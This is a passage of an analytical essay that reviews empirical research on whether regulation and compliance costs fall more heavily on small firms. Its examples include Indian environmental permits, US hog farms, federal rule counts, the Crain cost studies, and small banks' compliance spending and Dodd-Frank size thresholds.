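Dean, Brown and Stango (2000), in *Environmental Regulation as a Barrier to the Formation of Small Manufacturing Establishments*, studied new businesses in 170 manufacturing industries over ten years. Fewer small businesses started up in industries with more intense environmental regulation, but they found no effect on the number of large new establishments. They concluded that the rules gave small newcomers higher costs per unit. Dean and Brown (1995), in *Pollution Regulation as a Barrier to New Firm Entry*, had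 already found that environmental rules inhibited new firms from entering a variety of manufacturing industries.

Dean and colleagues' result seems to contradict Becker and Henderson's finding that strict rules shifted entry towards smaller companies, but the two studies made different comparisons. Becker and Henderson compared counties, and a small plant in a strict county could hope that regulators would concentrate on its larger neighbours. Dean and colleagues compared industries, and an industry with expensive pollution controls tends to need them wherever its plants are. Strict national rules could therefore deter small newcomers in general, even if the strictest counties deterred large ones more.

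Comparing industries has the same weakness here as in Pashigian's work. If expensive machinery became harder to finance during the decade, for example, small newcomers would have struggled in industries such as steel and paper regardless of the pollution rules.

### Lighter permits in India

A reform in India gives a better comparison, because it changed the rules for some industries and not for others that were equally polluting. Indian firms in most industries need an environmental permit before they can set up. The government classes each industry as Red, Orange or Green, with the heaviest duties for Red and the lightest for Green. Red firms pay higher fees, renew their permits more often, and can expect an inspection every two years instead of every ten or more.

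In 2016 the government gave each industry a pollution score out of 100 and reassigned the colours accordingly. Glass manufacturing and waste plastic reprocessing both scored 50, which moved glass from Red to Orange and left plastic reprocessing in Orange. *Environmental Permits, Regulatory Burden, and Firm Outcomes* (Kala, Haseeb and Fenske, 2025) compares industries that moved from Red to Orange with industries that were already Orange, using every permit application in five states from 2015 to 2018.

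Applications to set up new firms rose by about 30 percent in the industries that moved from Red to Orange, relative to those that had always been Orange. After the states implemented the new categories, new applicants were also 28.5 percent smaller, with 5.7 fewer workers on average. The typical applicant was already very small before the reform, with only eight workers.

The savings that brought them in came from permits with fewer conditions. Officials cut back particularly on the specific conditions that an officer writes for an individual firm, such as a requirement to install a certain kind of sewage tank. Permits were also less likely to restrict where a firm could locate. Fees fell by about two-thirds or more, but they had been so low that the saving was trivial for almost any firm. Officials did not decide applications faster or approve more of them.

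When industries moved from Orange to Green, neither the number nor the size of new applicants changed. Permit conditions hardly changed either, so it is difficult to tell whether small firms can cope with an intermediate burden or whether this second step down was too small to matter.

Standard business surveys would have missed the effect on small firms. In 2015 the five states received 4,463 applications for new permits, but India's main survey of manufacturers, which concentrates on larger firms, recorded only 1,020 new firms there. When Kala and colleagues repeated their analysis of firm size using the survey data, they found no clear effect.

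The 30 percent increase may overstate how many extra businesses the reform created. An entrepreneur deciding between glass and plastic might have chosen glass once its permit became less burdensome. That would add an application to one group and remove one from the other, without changing the total number of businesses. The study also did not measure how profits changed for firms already in these industries.

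*Opening the Brown Box* (De Simone, Naaraayanan and Sachdeva, 2023) looked at profits as well as entry under a different Indian policy, a cap on emissions. Fewer businesses started up in highly polluting industries, and markups (the gap between price and production cost) rose. Existing firms preserved their profitability by shifting towards products with higher margins. This fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument that limits on pollution can restrict competition, although existing firms' profits held steady rather than increasing.

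### Hog farms and size thresholds

Strict rules can also reduce the number of large firms if lawmakers aim the rules at them. Azzam, Nene and Schoengold (2015), in *Hog Industry Structure and the Stringency of Environmental Regulation*, studied the ten American states that produce the most hogs. Stricter environmental rules led to fewer large farms and had little effect on small ones.

The likely reason is that farms with more than 2,500 hogs have to meet stricter waste standards. Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, found that farms bunched just below this threshold. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012), they estimated that 7.7 percent of the farms that would otherwise have had 2,500 to 5,000 hogs in 2007 had stayed below 2,500. Among new farms the figure was 10.5 percent. A new farm can choose a smaller barn from the start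 because, unlike an existing farm, it hasn't already paid for a large one.

A size threshold can encourage entry instead of discouraging it. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) used water monitors downstream of Iowa hog farms to examine federal rules from 2003 that applied to the largest farms. Ammonia fell by 6 to 8 percent downstream of large farms, but pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt. In Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), Chen said the rules had encouraged many small and mid-sized farms to enter the industry and stay under the limit. Overall, the researchers detected no improvement in water quality.

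Earlier research on hog farms was less consistent. *Environmental Regulations and the Structure of U.S. Hog Farms* (Nene, Azzam and Schoengold, 2009) describes a 2001 study by Metcalfe that found significant compliance costs for small farms and no effect on large ones. A 2005 study by Kuo found that state rules had no influence on small producers leaving the industry. The number of hog farms fell from about three million in the 1950s to 65,000 in 2007, mostly for reasons such as better technology on large farms, so any effect of regulation on small farms would be hard to isolate.

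### Counting restrictions across the economy

Some economists have tried to measure how regulation affects entry in all industries at once. Most of them use RegData, a database from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Its software counts the words in the Code of Federal Regulations that create a duty or a ban, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited". It then estimates how likely each part of the code is to concern a given industry. If a part contains 1,000 of these words and has a 30 percent chance of being about trucking, it adds 300 to trucking's total.

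Bailey and Thomas (2017), in *Regulating Away Competition*, combined these totals with government figures on new firms and employment from 1998 to 2011. (Diana Thomas is not the Thomas who worked with Bartel.) More regulated industries had fewer new firms and slower job growth, and large firms were less likely than small ones to leave a heavily regulated industry. The Mercatus Center's summary of the 2015 working paper said the harm to employment was mainly in small firms, but the published abstract says that regulation held back job growth in all firms.

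Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, used the same database and found no such link. They tested whether the accumulation of rules explained why Americans had been starting fewer businesses and changing jobs less often over the previous 30 years. Tabarrok's post about the study, *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), quotes the economist Michael Mandel, who compared rules to pebbles in a stream, where one does nothing but a hundred can dam it. If this theory were right, business formation should have fallen most where regulation had grown most. Across industries from 1999 to 2011, Goldschlag and Tabarrok found no significant relationship between regulation and the rates at which workplaces opened or jobs appeared and disappeared.

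The two studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Bailey and Thomas counted new firms, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok used the rate at which new establishments opened, and an establishment can be a new branch of an old company. Suppose a rule stops ten independent pharmacies from opening and a national chain opens ten branches in their place. The number of new firms falls by ten but the number of new establishments stays the same, so establishment figures would not show this shift in favour of incumbents.

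The studies also addressed different questions. Regulation might reduce the number of new firms in heavily regulated industries without explaining a national decline in start-ups, if they were becoming just as rare in industries with few rules.

Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon tried to reconcile the conflicting results in *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019). New firms normally enter industries where existing firms are worth much more than their assets cost, a sign of high profits. In the United States, this pattern held until the late 1990s and then disappeared. They found that regulation and lobbying could explain the change, but economies of scale and the cost of technology could not. Regulation reduced the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries that spent heavily on lobbying. An average across firms of all sizes could hide this difference.

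Even so, cause and effect are hard to separate in all three studies. Regulators often write more rules for an industry as it matures, and mature industries tend to attract fewer start-ups anyway. Established firms may also lobby harder when business is getting worse, and worsening business would discourage newcomers whether or not the lobbying produced any rules.

The measure is crude because it gives every restriction equal weight. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against regulation, pointed out in *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?* that requirements to hang up a poster and to install scrubbers at a power plant each count as one restriction, although the scrubbers may cost billions of dollars. Measurement error of this kind usually makes a real relationship look weaker, so Goldschlag and Tabarrok's result is only modest evidence that regulation does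 not deter entry. The error cannot explain why Bailey and Thomas found an effect with the same data.

A count of restrictive words also doesn't distinguish rules that apply only to new firms from rules that apply to all firms, though the two could affect entry very differently. In Ryan's study, the important change was one certification requirement for new cement plants, which would add little to the industry's count.

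## Do small firms spend proportionately more on compliance?

Most arguments that regulation favours large firms assume that larger firms spend less on compliance per unit of output, which a count of restrictions does not show. The meat plants fit that assumption, but Evans's figures on pollution control do not. Two later studies with far more data than Evans had both found that the smallest American businesses spend proportionately less on compliance than large ones. The best-known estimates to the contrary come from methodologically weak studies done for a government office that represents small businesses and for a manufacturers' lobby.

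### What plants spent on pollution control

The Census Bureau asked manufacturers about their pollution control costs in most years from 1974 to 1994, and again in 1999 and 2005. Becker and colleagues matched the answers to each plant's sales and employment, which gave them 321,526 yearly records. They added up what a plant spent on running its controls, including wages, energy, contractors and wear on the equipment, and divided the total by its sales. They then compared plants of different sizes, adjusting for industry, state and year.

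Plants with 1,000 or more workers spent $1.91 to $5.49 more on compliance per $1,000 of output (about 0.2 to 0.5 percent of sales) than plants with fewer than 50. The range is wide because many plants, especially small ones, reported no spending.

| Workers at the plant | Share reporting no spending |
|---|---|
| 1–49 | 51% |
| 50–99 | 31% |
| 100–249 | 21% |
| 250–499 | 14% |
| 500–999 | 9% |
| 1,000 or more | 5% |

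Some of these plants may have had no pollution to control, and others may have ignored the rules. Some probably did spend money but reported zero anyway, and the Census Bureau had little reason to check a small plant's answer. Becker and colleagues could not tell which zeros were real, so they used two models with opposite assumptions:

- The two-part model treats every zero as true. It estimates the chance that a plant spends anything, estimates how much the spending plants spend, and multiplies the two. This model produces the $1.91.
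- The Heckman selection model treats every zero as hiding some spending. It estimates what all plants would have reported, allowing for the possibility that plants with visible spending are unusual. This model produces the $5.49.

The true figure should lie between the two, and closer to $1.91 if most of the zeros are real. The higher figure is also less reliable because a Heckman model works best with a variable that affects whether a plant reports spending but not how much it spends, and Becker and colleagues had no such variable. When they also adjusted for a plant's age and whether its company owned other plants, the range fell to $1.34–$4.41.

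Averages that include plants with no spending can also hide a higher burden on the small plants that comply. Becker and colleagues preferred two versions of the two-part model. Among plants that reported some spending, spending per dollar of output fell as plants grew in one version, and fell and then rose in the other. Suppose half of all small plants spend nothing and the other half spend $8 per $1,000 of output, while every large plant spends $6. Small plants then spend only $4 on average, but a small plant that obeys the rules pays a third more per dollar of output than its large competitors.

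Pollution control can have economies of scale even if large plants spend proportionately more on it. Becker and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Hartman and others, which found some evidence that the cost of removing a ton of air pollution fell as plants removed more of it. A large plant could pay less per ton and still spend more per dollar of sales if the rules or the inspectors make it remove a greater share of its pollution. Becker and colleagues concluded that lighter rules, lighter enforcement or both favoured small plants by enough to outweigh any disadvantage in compliance costs, but they did not separate the effect of the rules from that of enforcement.

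### Compliance work across the economy

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tried to measure all compliance, not just pollution control, by looking at what employees do. They used a database that describes each occupation by its tasks, and identified 829 of the 19,636 tasks as related to government rules. From these they estimated the share of time each occupation spends on compliance. The share was highest for compliance officers, at 34 percent, and zero for about two-thirds of occupations. They then applied the estimates to data from 2002 to 2014 from a government survey of jobs and wages, which covers about 1.2 million workplaces every three years.

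The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance by the narrowest definition, and 3.33 percent by a broad one that includes tax paperwork. This measure seems to track real changes in regulation. It fell for oil and gas producers after a 2005 law exempted them from some environmental rules, and rose when the government tightened the rules after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. RegData, the word count that Bailey and Thomas used, rose after the 2005 law even though the law loosened regulation.

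Compliance took up the largest share of wages at firms with around 500 employees. Their share was 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. The *Review of Financial Studies* version of the paper (2026) gives the same figures. By the narrow definition, the share was roughly 1.1 percent at firms with one or two employees, 1.7 percent at firms with around 500 and 1.4 percent at firms with more than 4,000. The pattern also held when Trebbi and colleagues compared firms in the same industry and state, although it was weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

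These results contradict the claim that compliance gets cheaper as firms grow, since even the largest firms spent a share of wages about 25 percent higher than the smallest. But this measure, like Evans's cost per employee, can mislead when large firms use more machinery. Suppose wages are 40 percent of sales at a small firm and 25 percent at a large one. If the small firm spends 1.1 percent of its wages on compliance and the large one 1.4 percent, the large firm still has the advantage, because compliance costs it 0.35 percent of sales, compared with 0.44 percent for the small firm.

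The gap between mid-sized and large firms is also modest. It is a quarter of a percentage point of wages, or $125,000 a year for a firm with a $50 million wage bill, which is unlikely to determine which firms survive in most industries. This is an average over all rules, though, and a single rule can still matter a great deal to one industry.

### Fixed costs, exemptions and enforcement

Trebbi and colleagues looked into why the share rises and then falls. Fixed costs are the most likely reason for the fall. At a firm with 50 employees, a manager or an engineer usually handles compliance alongside other work, because there isn't enough compliance work for a full-time specialist. A large firm can hire specialists and spread their salaries over more output. The proportion of compliance work that specialists do is almost three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50.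 This is only indirect evidence of fixed costs, since large firms might also need specialists because they face more complicated rules.

The rise could come from tiering or from weaker enforcement against small firms. To separate the two, Trebbi and colleagues used changes in requirements and enforcement over time at 12 federal agencies. They measured requirements by the hours each agency expected firms to need as it added and removed rules, and enforcement by the number of agency staff in regulatory jobs. Then they checked which compliance tasks firms spent more on after each kind of change.

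Tasks that grew mainly with new requirements accounted for 97 percent of the gap between the smallest firms and those with around 500 employees. Tasks that grew mainly with enforcement took up about the same share of wages at firms of every size. New requirements raised compliance spending less at the smallest firms than at medium-sized and large ones, as expected if many rules exempt small firms.

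This is good evidence that small firms escape many requirements, but weaker evidence that they escape them legally. A ten-person workshop that ignores a new rule because no inspector visits also spends less on the tasks the rule was supposed to create. Staff numbers at a federal agency don't show whether its inspectors visit large firms or small ones, and they leave out state inspectors.

### The Crain studies

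Politicians and journalists have widely quoted a series of studies that found a much heavier burden on small firms. *The Impact of Federal Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (2010), written by Nicole Crain and Mark Crain for the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, put the yearly cost of federal rules at $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 employees, 36 percent more than in firms with 500 or more. Crain and Crain updated the estimates for the National Association of Manufacturers in *The Cost of Federal Regulation to the U.S. Economy* (2023). Their figures include lost economic output as well as compliance spending.

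| Yearly cost per employee | Under 50 employees | 50–99 employees | 100 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic rules | $5,600 | $8,300 | $8,500 |
| Environmental rules | $6,000 | $2,300 | $1,800 |
| Tax compliance | $1,900 | $2,200 | $1,000 |
| Workplace safety and homeland security | $1,200 | $1,000 | $800 |
| All federal rules | $14,700 | $13,800 | $12,200 |

The higher total for small firms depends entirely on environmental rules. Excluding those rules, the cost would be $8,700 per employee in small firms, $11,500 in medium-sized firms and $10,400 in large ones. This resembles the pattern that Trebbi and colleagues found, but the resemblance partly results from the Crains' method, which allowed for small firms' exemptions when dividing up the cost of economic rules.

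The environmental row is based on an estimate that a firm 1 percent larger spends 0.43 percent less per employee on pollution control. At that rate, a firm ten times as large would spend 63 percent less per employee. Becker and colleagues found the opposite when they measured spending per employee instead of per dollar of output. Plants with at least 1,000 workers spent $225 to $959 more per employee than plants with fewer than 50, in 1979 dollars.

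In *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), the economist Winston Harrington reviewed an earlier study in the series and found it "deeply problematic". According to Becker and colleagues, Harrington wrote that the claim of economies of scale in pollution control was "utterly without foundation". A 2001 study by Mark Crain and Thomas Hopkins measured firm size by both employees and sales but used only the employee result, although the sales result showed the opposite.

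Large firms usually have both more employees and more sales, so the two results have to be combined. Suppose that doubling a firm's workforce while its sales stay the same cuts pollution spending per employee by 25 percent, and that doubling its sales with the same workforce raises it by 35 percent. A firm with twice the workforce and twice the sales would then spend about 1 percent more per employee, not the 25 percent less that the first result alone would suggest.

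The 2023 study's reference list includes neither Harrington's review nor the study by Becker and colleagues. Crain and Crain acknowledge an earlier paper by Becker, which found that the effect of size varies by pollutant. They also cite Dean and colleagues in support of economies of scale, but that study measured how many small plants opened, not what they spent.

The workplace safety figures are no better as evidence. In the 2010 study, the Crains assumed, rather than estimated, that safety and homeland security rules cost 20 percent more per employee in small firms than in medium-sized ones, and 20 percent less in large firms. The 2023 figures of $1,200, $1,000 and $800 have exactly those proportions.

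Crain and Crain also surveyed 283 manufacturers in 2023 and estimated from the answers that small manufacturers spent $72,765 per employee on in-house compliance staff, compared with $10,171 at medium-sized firms and $21,708 at large ones. The figure for small firms cannot be right, because their entire payroll was only about $55,000 per employee, according to Census data in the same study. Even if benefits added a third to that, compliance staff would account for practically all of what small manufacturers spent on pay and benefits.

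The Crains probably erred when they scaled up the survey answers. They multiplied the average cost per firm by the number of small manufacturers in the country, which have nine employees on average. The small firms in the survey had an average of 2.6 full-time staff working on compliance, so they probably had far more than nine employees.

Most public criticism of the Crains has concerned their estimate of the total cost, which was $1.75 trillion in the 2010 study. Over 70 percent of it came from economic rules, whose cost they estimated by comparing countries' incomes with their scores on an index of regulatory quality. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* (2011) quotes one of the index's creators, Aart Kraay, who told the Crains that it measures how good people think regulation is, not how strict it is. When the Service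 ran a similar analysis, the index had no discernible effect on income. Irons and Green (2011), in *Flaws call for rejecting Crain and Crain model*, also concluded that the total was not worth repeating.

The Crains replied that the index reflects strictness in practice, but they did not give the Service their data. In 2023 they switched to another index and compared the United States with five high-scoring countries instead of a theoretical maximum. The dispute has little bearing on whether small firms pay more. The Crains' estimates for economic rules are higher for large firms, so dropping those estimates would make the small firms' disadvantage look bigger.

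Their tax figures are more plausible, because even a tiny business has to file returns. Trebbi and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Hopkins in which paperwork and tax compliance cost the smallest firms about twice as much, relative to sales, as the largest.

### What spending figures leave out

The newer figures, like Evans's, leave out firms that closed or never opened because of a rule. Trebbi and colleagues' data begin in 2002, about 30 years after the main federal pollution laws. By then, many of the firms least able to cope with those laws had probably already closed.

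Surveys can also miss the cost of starting up. If a new firm has to spend $300,000 on permits, legal advice and record-keeping systems before it opens, and $20,000 a year after that, a survey five years later will record only the $20,000. Trebbi and colleagues did not separately measure the one-off costs of learning the rules and setting up systems, and they acknowledged that these can be a substantial barrier. They cited Ryan's cement study as a case where leaving out such costs would make a large difference.

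Their measure also excludes outside lawyers, accountants and consultants, so a small firm that hands all its compliance work to a consultant would appear to spend almost nothing on it. Trebbi and colleagues thought this exclusion mattered little, because in two industry surveys outside advisers accounted for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. But these averages may mostly reflect large firms. In the Crains' survey, half of the manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees hired outside advisers to help with federal rules.

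Trebbi and colleagues may also have missed some of the time that owners spend on compliance. They assumed that people in the same occupation spend the same share of their time on compliance regardless of firm size. To check this, they compared 14 million job advertisements and found that mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation. That supports their result, but job advertisements don't cover the paperwork that owners do themselves.

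Finally, a firm can avoid a rule by giving up business. A company with 49 employees might turn down a contract worth $200,000 in profit because hiring a fiftieth employee would subject it to the rule. It would spend nothing on compliance but lose $200,000 because of the rule. Trebbi and colleagues note that Europe has unusually many firms that are too small to be efficient and unusually few mid-sized ones, which researchers attribute partly to rules that are stricter for larger firms. They also cite a 2023 study by Singla, which used a different measure of cost and found that rising regulatory costs made small firms smaller and large firms larger.

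### When exemptions outweigh fixed costs

Suppose a rule requires a yearly audit that costs $100,000 regardless of the firm's size. The table compares a version that applies to all firms with one that exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees.

| Employees | Cost per employee, no exemption | Cost per employee, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 50 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 500 | $200 | $200 |
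| 5,000 | $20 | $20 |

The exemption changes the smallest firm's cost per employee from the highest to the lowest. The firm with 50 employees is then worst off, because it pays 100 times as much per employee as the largest firm and competes with exempt firms. Real firms cross many thresholds as they grow, which may be why the share of wages spent on compliance keeps rising until firms reach about 500 employees.

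Fixed costs are most likely to make small firms spend proportionately more when a rule covers firms of every size, requires about the same work from each, and is enforced against small firms. The rule requiring hazard plans at meat plants met these conditions once the temporary delays for smaller plants ended, and the smallest plants paid several times more per pound than the largest. Exemptions are most likely to offset fixed costs when the threshold is high enough to exempt most small firms, or when the main expense grows with output, as it often does with pollution control equipment. A tiered rule can still favour the largest firms over mid-sized rivals, though not over the smallest firms.

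## Do compliance costs weigh more on small banks?

Small American banks report spending a much larger share of their running costs on compliance than bigger banks do. Many of the rules apply to banks of every size, as with the hazard plans at meat plants, and examiners visit even the smallest banks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked more than 60 small institutions which rules they found most burdensome. Their answers, reported in *Analyzing Regulatory Burden* (2018), included reporting data on mortgages and checking transactions for signs of crime.

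Banking has the clearest data on fixed compliance costs. Thousands of banks of very different sizes are in roughly the same business, they all file detailed accounts with regulators, and an annual survey collects figures on their compliance spending. The main weakness is that these figures are the banks' own estimates.

### What small banks report

The survey comes from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state banking regulators. It asks community banks, which are mostly small and local, how much they spend on compliance in five categories: staff, data processing, accounting and auditing, consulting, and legal advice.

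The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely, analysed survey answers from 469 banks for 2014. A later St. Louis Fed report used three years of surveys and more than 1,000 banks, according to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*. The percentages in the table are shares of non-interest expenses, which are a bank's running costs excluding the interest it pays.

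| | Banks with under $100 million in assets | Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff, 2014 | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| All compliance costs, 2014 | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Average compliance cost per bank, 2014 | $163,800 | $1.8 million |
| All compliance costs, 2014–2016 | nearly 10% | just over 5% |

In 2014, the larger banks spent about 11 times as much on compliance as the smaller ones, but the percentages imply that their total running costs were about 33 times as large. Compliance costs therefore rose with bank size, so they were not purely fixed, but they rose much more slowly than other costs.

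Dahl, Meyer and Neely checked whether larger banks spent proportionately less because they complied less well. They compared the confidential ratings that examiners give a bank's management, and found that the groups of larger banks tended to include more with top ratings. The ratings cover risk management in general, so they are only a rough guide to compliance.

The three economists warned that small banks might exaggerate their costs and that the banks that answered might not be typical. They also excluded more than half of the 974 banks that responded, including those that reported no compliance spending. If some of those were small banks that really did spend very little, the average for small banks is too high.

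The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The smallest banks' share was three times the largest banks' share in the 2014 data, but less than twice as high in the three-year data. The average for all banks also rose from 5.5 percent in 2014 to just over 8 percent in 2015, then fell to 7.7 percent in 2016. CSBS attributes the fall to banks having paid the one-off costs of new mortgage rules. The earlier rise of almost half is harder to explain, and may partly reflect which banks answered.

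### Ten years of the survey

Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, used the surveys from 2015 to 2024. Each year, between 370 and 606 banks, or 9 to 12 percent of the country's commercial banks, gave cost estimates. Siems divided each year's banks into four equal groups by assets and compared the smallest group with the largest. In 2024, banks in the smallest group had less than $188 million in assets, and those in the largest had more than $922 million.

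The table shows the share of each type of spending that banks attributed to compliance. The last column shows the number of years in which the difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Type of spending | Smallest quarter, range over ten years | Largest quarter, range over ten years | Years with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% | 10 |
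| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% | 10 |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% | 9 |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% | 10 |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% | 1 |

The gap between small and large banks is widest for consulting, but the gap for staff matters more because staff account for around two-thirds of all compliance spending. The staff gap has narrowed. In 2015, the smallest banks attributed 12.4 percent of their staff costs to compliance and the largest 5.6 percent. By 2024, the figures were 13.9 and 9.6 percent. The banks in the largest group were also bigger by then, which makes the narrowing more surprising if these costs are mostly fixed.

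Siems compared simple averages without adjusting for differences in what the banks do. The smallest banks lend much more to farmers, for example, and the largest lend more against commercial property. Different rules apply to those businesses, so part of the gap could come from the banks' mix of business rather than their size.

CSBS has an interest in the result because its members license and supervise many of the small banks in question, and it campaigns for lighter rules for them. In *Too Small to Scale*, an article for CSBS, Siems and Ross suggest less frequent examinations and complete exemptions from some rules. They also write that the smallest banks devote more than a fifth of their data-processing and staff spending to compliance, although the staff figure never rose above 15.5 percent. State regulators also help run the survey. The Missouri Division of Finance, a CSBS member, administered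 it in Missouri, according to the agency's *Federal Reserve Study*.

Bankers who want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate their compliance costs. But this could create the gap only if small banks exaggerated more than large ones. If every bank doubled its figures, the ratio of the smallest banks' share to the largest banks' share would stay the same. Small banks may well have exaggerated more, since the case for relief is mainly about them. If they did so every year, the exaggeration would not show up in ten years of consistent results.

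### What banks gave up to avoid the rules

Economists can avoid relying on banks' answers by looking at what banks do to escape a rule. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, added duties at two sizes:

- At $10 billion in assets, a bank had to run annual stress tests (simulations of how it would cope with a crisis), accept a cap on debit card fees, report to a new consumer protection agency and set up a risk committee with independent directors.
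- At $50 billion, it also faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements, further stress tests and an annual plan for how it could be wound up.

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) found that banks bunched just below both thresholds after the Act, and used this bunching to estimate what the duties cost.

Suppose a bank would be most profitable with $10.5 billion in assets. If it shrinks to just under $10 billion, it gives up some profit but avoids the duties, so it will shrink only if the duties would cost more than the lost profit. A bank whose most profitable size is $15 billion would lose too much by shrinking, so it accepts the duties. For a bank somewhere between these sizes, the profit lost by shrinking equals the cost of the duties. The more banks there are just below the threshold, the larger that bank must be, and the higher the cost of the duties.

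If *x* is the best size of this borderline bank divided by the threshold, and ln is the natural logarithm, the model gives:

cost of the duties as a share of profit = 1 − (1 + ln *x*) ÷ *x*

In the 2021 working paper, Alvero and colleagues estimated that the most profitable size for the borderline bank at the lower threshold was about $10.97 billion, so *x* is 1.097 and the cost is 0.41 percent of profit. That is surprisingly low for a bank willing to give up 9 percent of its assets. But a bank has to offer higher interest rates to attract more deposits, so when it shrinks, it can pay its depositors less. It then earns about 9 percent more on each dollar it keeps, which almost makes up for the lost assets.

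The low estimate therefore depends on the assumption that a bank's last billion dollars of assets adds almost nothing to its profit. If banks were giving up profitable growth to stay below the threshold, the same bunching would mean that the duties cost them more.

At the $50 billion threshold, the extra duties cost another 0.11 percent of profit. A bank of that size earned about $800 million a year, so both sets of duties cost it about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. By the same calculation, a bank that has just crossed $10 billion pays about $650,000 a year.

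Several checks suggest that banks were avoiding the rules. They did not bunch at $10 billion or $50 billion before the Act, or at round numbers with no legal significance, such as $20 billion. When Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at the lower threshold and almost disappeared at the higher one.

Alvero and colleagues compared their estimates with published figures for the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act. The published cost was 0.9 percent of profit in figures from JPMorgan and Citigroup, 1.8 percent in an estimate by the think tank American Action Forum, and 9.9 percent in a magazine's survey of ten banks. Alvero and colleagues took the gap as a sign that banks inflate their costs to win lighter rules.

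That may be true, but the figures don't all measure the same costs. Bunching estimates include only the cost of duties that begin at a size threshold. They leave out rules that apply at every size, because a bank can't avoid those by shrinking. A bank answering a survey about the Act may well include the cost of those rules.

The method also cannot test the smallest banks' claims about their costs, because a bank with $90 million in assets is far below both thresholds. The sample leaves out banks with less than $1 billion in assets, and the estimate for the lower threshold uses only banks with between $3 billion and $40 billion.

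### Why so few new banks opened

American investors opened an average of 185 new banks a year between 1960 and 2006, but fewer than seven a year between 2010 and 2024. The fall came just as the government was tightening regulation, so many people blamed the new rules.

Interest rates are another possible cause. The Federal Reserve kept its main rate near zero from 2008. The Richmond Fed explained in a 2015 briefing that this lowered what banks could charge for loans and narrowed the gap between lending and deposit rates, from which they earn much of their profit. Adams and Gramlich (2016), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, modelled investors' decisions to open banks from 1976 to 2013. They estimated that at least 75 percent of the fall in new bank openings would have happened without any change in regulation. Regulation did not necessarily cause the rest, and they found its separate effect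 difficult to quantify.

Low interest rates now look less convincing as the main explanation for why so few new banks open. The Federal Reserve raised its rate above 5 percent in 2023, and community banks' income rose, but only nine new banks opened that year. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) concluded that technology was the most important cause. Online banking lets an existing bank serve a town where it has no branch, which leaves less room for a new one. People also moved from rural areas to cities, where competition was stronger.

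Jones and colleagues used yearly national figures from 1960 to 2023. Their model predicts 182 new banks in a year when every factor is at its long-run average. The table shows how that number changes when one factor rises by one standard deviation, a typical swing.

| Factor | Change in new banks per year |
|---|---|
| Business investment in information technology | −88 |
| Capital that founders put into a new bank | −57 |
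| Pages in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules | −34 |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | +75 |

I would not put much weight on this ranking. Investment in technology grew over most of the period, so its apparent effect could reflect almost anything else that grew. When the model also included the spread of online and mobile banking, the effect of technology investment was no longer statistically significant. The page count covers rules for the whole economy, not just banks. The capital founders need also depends partly on what regulators demand, so regulation may matter more than the page count alone suggests.

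Still, the rules that followed the 2008 crisis probably don't explain the whole decline. Fewer new banks had already opened in each recovery since 1983 than in the one before, although new banks stayed fairly stable as a share of all banks until the 2007–2009 recession.

### Did compliance costs push small banks to merge?

The number of community banks fell by about 24 percent between 2010 and 2017, mostly because they merged with each other and few new ones opened, according to GAO's *Community Banks* (2018). GAO modelled how mergers and openings from 2003 to 2009 had depended on the economy, local markets and the banks' characteristics. It then compared the model's predictions for 2010 to 2016 with what happened.

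Those factors explained most of the decline. Regulation could explain part of the rest, but so could new technology and competition from nonbank lenders. A model like this may also understate the role of regulation, because if new rules weaken a bank's finances and its owners then sell, the sale can be counted as an effect of weak finances. GAO advised caution because it could not isolate the combined effect of many rules.

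Bankers gave regulation a larger role. In the last of the three surveys the St. Louis Fed used, 85 percent said regulatory costs were important when they considered offers to buy their bank, according to the trade publication Banking Exchange. Compliance costs therefore probably contributed to some sales, but the survey does not show how many of those banks would have stayed independent under lighter rules, because an owner can have several important reasons to sell.

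Bankers can also be wrong about what a rule requires. One bank told GAO that a new mortgage disclosure rule had slowed its small business lending, but officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, said the rule probably did not apply to those loans. If they were right, the delays were unnecessary. A small bank without a compliance specialist may be more likely to make such mistakes.

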